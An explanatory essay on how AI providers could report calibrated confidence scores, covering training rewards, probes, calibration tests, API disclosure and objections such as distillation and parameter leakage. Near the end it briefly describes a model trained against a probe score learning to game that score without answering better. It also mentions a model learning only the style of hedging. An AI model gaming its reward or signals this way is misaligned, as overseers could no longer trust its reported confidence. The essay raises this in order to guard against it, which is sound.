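A model can state its confidence in the reply, as a number or a phrase, without any change to the API. The provider pays for extra training and a few more tokens per answer. Because the hidden states stay private, the customer can't check whether the stated confidence matches them, and without training it often doesn't match the model's accuracy either. According to *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026), Qwen3-4B tends to be overconfident, most of all when it has to give a number.

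In April 2026, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, showed how much training can help. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. If the model stated confidence p, the reward was

2p − p² for a correct answer, and −p² for a wrong one.

This makes honesty the best policy. If the model's real chance of being right is q, its expected reward is

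q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

which is highest when p = q. With a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average and stating 0.9 earns only 0.27.

Training cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.383 to 0.049 and left accuracy about the same (34.5% before, 35.8% after). The share of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

A model that gets about 36% of questions right could reach a low ECE by giving every answer a confidence of 0.36, which would be useless. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A constant confidence of 0.36 would score 0.36 × 0.64, or about 0.23. The trained model scored 0.166, so its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

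Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker in the middle of its reasoning. The reward was 5 for a correct answer without the marker, 3.5 for a correct answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If q is the chance of a correct answer, using the marker gives a higher expected reward when 3.5q > 5q − 2(1 − q), which is when q is below about 57%.

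Average accuracy across six sets of factual questions rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, and the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. On a separate development set, a system that combined the marker with a small hidden-state probe sent 576 of 653 wrong answers (88%) to a document search, compared with 128 of 848 (15%) without the training.

Customers of closed models wouldn't get the full benefit, since they can't run the probe and usually see only a summary of the reasoning. The provider would have to keep the markers in the summary or report them in a separate field.

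#### Limits of stated confidence

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that training that rewards a model's written confidence can leave right and wrong answers with the same stated confidence. Its method, CREDO, trains a numerical readout instead, and had the best accuracy and calibration on maths and code. A provider could return such a readout as an API field, much like a probe score.

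The timing of the score also matters. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before reasoning, which estimates whether the model will solve the problem, from confidence stated after answering, which estimates whether that answer is right. A customer choosing between a cheap and an expensive model needs the estimate made before reasoning, while a customer deciding whether to trust an answer needs the one made after it.

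Models also sometimes leave out the confidence they were asked to give. In the study of computer-use agents, about half of the calls to Gemini came back without it. A field that the provider's software fills in wouldn't have this problem.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, May 2026) proposes a different training target, in which a model's wording matches how consistently it would answer. "I am confident" would then mean that the model would probably give the same answer again. This is easier to achieve than a correct probability because it depends only on the model, not on the world. An outsider can test it by asking the same question ten times. But, like semantic entropy, this kind of confidence misses errors that the model makes consistently, so a provider that returns such a score should say that it measures consistency.

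Yona and colleagues also warn that a model might learn only the style of hedging, such as expressing doubt whenever a question mentions an obscure name. They suggest testing whether the model's internal state causes the hedging, which outsiders can't do with a closed model.

### Does a score help people decide?

Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *From Calibration to Collaboration*, argue that researchers should judge uncertainty measures by whether they help people make better decisions. They reviewed 40 methods whose stated aim was to help users, and found that the field rarely tests this. Studies with human participants are scarce, and of the 22 benchmarks that at least two of the methods used:

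- 17 test factual questions or common sense, although factual questions make up only 6.3% of requests in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
- 15 are multiple choice, including classification tasks.
- Two connect to a real task, use realistic questions and are hard for people.
- None covers decisions where a mistake would do serious harm.

Most of the AUROC and ECE figures for probes come from question sets such as TriviaQA and MMLU. A more convincing test of an uncertainty score would give some customer service agents a model's answers alone and others the same answers with scores, then count how many wrong answers each group passes on to customers.

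A useful uncertainty score has to separate right answers from wrong ones, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. Yona and colleagues simulated a provider that withholds its least certain answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.71, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At 0.85 it would still lose about 28%, and it would need an AUROC of at least 0.95 to lose less than 5%. The best probes that Li and colleagues tested averaged 0.75, so a returned score wouldn't let anyone filter out most errors without also losing many correct answers.

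A score could still help a customer choose which answers to check. Checking an answer is worthwhile when (1 − p) × L > c, where p is the chance that the answer is right, L is the cost of acting on a wrong answer and c is the cost of checking. If a check costs $2 and always finds the error, and a mistake costs $50, the customer should check every answer with a score below 0.96. If a mistake costs $5, the cutoff is 0.6. An answer with a score of 0.8 is worth checking only in the first case, so the provider should return the score and let customers set the cutoff. Jev already returns a number and lets the developer's code decide what to do with it, as Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* explains.

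If the provider rounds scores to one decimal place, every score above 0.95 becomes 1.0, and a customer can't apply a cutoff of 0.98. For a model that is usually right, most scores would round to the top one or two values. Adding a few steps at the top, such as 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999, would fix this.

### Objections

Worries about copying and leaked parameters apply mainly to logprobs. The other objections apply to any kind of score.

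#### Copying the model

A competitor can train its own model on a closed model's outputs, a process called distillation. Logprobs make this more efficient because they give the probabilities of other words the model could have chosen at each step, as well as the word it chose. The O'Reilly article acknowledges this risk but notes that distilling from only the top few probabilities is suboptimal. It also argues that developers who can't get the information they need may move to open models. That gives providers a reason to accept the risk, but it doesn't make copying harder.

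A rounded score gives a competitor very little information. A score rounded to one decimal place has eleven possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, per answer, while the logprobs of a 500-token answer contain 10,000 numbers. A competitor could use the scores to discard doubtful answers before training on the rest, but it can do much the same by asking each question several times and keeping the answers that agree.

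#### Revealing parameters

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) report in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that token-level outputs can reveal some of a closed model's parameters. Chen and Gong (2026) found in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that some leakage can persist even when an API withholds probabilities.

Withholding logprobs therefore protects less than it seems to, and it has a downside. Finlayson and colleagues prefer to see the leak as a feature, because the leaked information lets customers check which model an API is serving and notice unannounced updates. They also found no obvious fix that wouldn't make the API much less useful or require a very different kind of model. A provider may reasonably disagree that the leak is a feature in its best model, so Chauvin's narrower request is more realistic.

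This objection is weak if the provider returns a rounded probe score, because each score is one coarse measurement of a hidden state and the customer doesn't know the probe's weights. An outsider can recover a hidden state from scores, as described in the previous section, only if they can choose the weights and see precise results.

#### Misleading scores on other questions

A provider can calibrate a score only on the questions it has. *Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) makes this argument against TypeSafe's claim that Jev's probabilities are calibrated. Two companies that send Jev the same email and the same question get the same probability, even if spam is much more common at one of them.

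For example, suppose half of the first company's email is spam, and 70% of the emails that score 0.7 there are spam. The odds that one of these emails is spam are 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33. At the second company, spam looks the same but makes up only 10% of email, so the odds before reading an email are 0.11 instead of 1. Multiplying 0.11 by 2.33 gives odds of 0.26, or a probability of 21%, so a score of 0.7 is more than three times too high there.

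Molas advises customers to treat the numbers as scores and recalibrate them on their own labelled examples. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) used only 50 labelled examples to fit a single number, the temperature, and cut the calibration error by a third. The method divides the model's logits by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a temperature above 1 makes the model less confident. With a temperature of 2, a yes/no probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81.

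Every form of disclosure has this weakness. Logprobs may create fewer false expectations, because nobody presents them as the chance that an answer is right. A provider that returns a score should specify the kinds of questions used to calibrate it.

#### Misreading

Customers already struggle with logprobs. In the OpenAI forum thread *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)*, a developer asked the model to rate a text from 1 to 10 and got an 8, but the logprobs seemed to make 7 more than a thousand times as likely as 8. The listed probabilities add up to less than 2 in 100 million, so nearly all the probability must have been on an unlisted token. The developer was probably looking at the wrong position in the output. A single score per answer would avoid this kind of mistake.

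*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) warns that better-calibrated scores can make people defer to a confident answer even when the reasoning behind it is flawed. Answers with a well-calibrated score of 0.95 are still wrong about one time in twenty, and people may stop looking for those errors. This risk is a good reason to test scores on people, as Devic and colleagues recommend, but a weaker reason to withhold them, since the same people already read fluent wrong answers with no warning.

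A single score also doesn't show why the model is uncertain. Yona and colleagues point out that the question may be ambiguous or the model may not know the answer. The user should rephrase the question in the first case and look up the answer in the second. The provider could return a short reason with the score, but a probe trained only on whether answers were right or wrong can't identify that reason.

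#### Training against the score

If a provider rewards a model for high probe scores during training, the model can learn to produce hidden states that score well without giving better answers. Guo and colleagues avoided this by basing the reward on whether the answer was correct. Providers should also keep the probe out of the reward, and refit and retest it after each round of training.

Customers can also make scores misleading by selecting answers for their high scores. Suppose a customer samples ten answers to a question, each with a 60% chance of being right, and the scores vary at random between 0.5 and 0.7. If the customer always keeps the answer with the highest score, that score will usually be close to 0.7, nearly ten points too high. Rewriting a prompt until the scores go up has the same effect. Customers can correct for this by grading a sample of the answers they keep.

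#### Advertising doubt

Yona and colleagues write that providers are often unwilling to make their models decline uncertain questions, because doing so suppresses correct answers along with errors. Users may also prefer answers that sound decisive. Returning the score in an API field avoids much of this problem, because the model can answer every question as confidently as before and each developer can decide whether to show the score to users, use it to trigger a check, or ignore it.

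Jev's launch suggests that developers don't mind a product that reports its uncertainty. Over 100,000 people joined TypeSafe's online community within a week, and the company paused new signups for several days because of demand. Jev is also fast and cheap, so the probabilities weren't the only attraction. TypeSafe also published a list of the model's weaknesses. According to Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can't Write a Sentence*, Jev counts unreliably, loses accuracy on multi-step questions and drifts when the input contains a lot of irrelevant material.

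A provider that honestly reports low scores could look worse than a competitor that reports inflated ones. Customers would need to tell which provider is being honest, and they can do this without access to either model's activations.

### How outsiders can test a returned score

Testing a returned score requires only questions, replies and grades:

1. Write new questions of the kind that matter, and send them to the API.
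2. Save each answer with its score, and grade the answers without looking at the scores.
3. Group the answers by score, and compare the share of correct answers in each group with the score.
4. Calculate the AUROC to see whether wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones.

Suppose the provider scores 100 answers at 0.9 and 72 of them prove correct. The standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 100), or about 0.045, so the gap of 0.18 between 0.9 and 0.72 is four standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance. Rounding doesn't explain it either, because a score that rounds to 0.9 is at least 0.85. The provider's score is therefore overconfident on these questions.

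Smaller gaps take more answers to detect. If the true share were 0.87, the evaluator would need about 500 answers with a score of 0.9 to reduce the standard error to 0.015, and the gap of 0.03 would then be only two standard errors.

Islam ran this kind of test on Jev in September 2026, using 1,232 customer messages from a public banking dataset with 77 possible categories. Answers with a probability of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time, about 21 points below the middle of that range. Even if the lower group had only 50 messages, that gap would be three standard errors. The API calls cost $0.094.

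Tech Trenches describes a larger test by another engineer, who sent Jev about 22,500 calls from ten public datasets for an estimated $2.19. The test included 1,105 cases from InjecAgent, a set of attacks that hide instructions in the text an AI agent reads. On these cases, 41.1% of Jev's answers (about 454) had a certainty of at least 0.90, and all of those were correct. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.7%.

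An evaluator can also check whether a provider's score is worth paying for by using the same graded answers to compute the AUROC of a surrogate model or of five repeated samples. If the provider's score doesn't beat these baselines, customers lose little by ignoring it. If it does, and the score is computed from the model's internals, the difference roughly measures what access to those internals adds.

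Good results don't establish that the score comes from a probe, just as they don't in a probe audit on the provider's servers. The method matters because different methods fail on different questions. Repeated sampling misses errors that the model makes consistently, and a probe may fail on a topic that was missing from its training data.

The result also covers only the questions in the test. A score that is accurate on banking messages may be far off on contracts, and the evaluator can't check this without grading answers about contracts.

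The result also does not carry over to a new version. Islam tested jev-1.13-20260917, whose name includes a date, so readers can tell whether the result still applies.

Chauvin describes a way to detect unannounced model changes from text alone. It finds short inputs for which the model's first token varies, then sends them regularly, because even a small change to the model tends to change how often each token appears. This method would miss the change if a provider refit only the probe, since the scores would change without any change in the answers. A customer would notice only by running the graded questions again.
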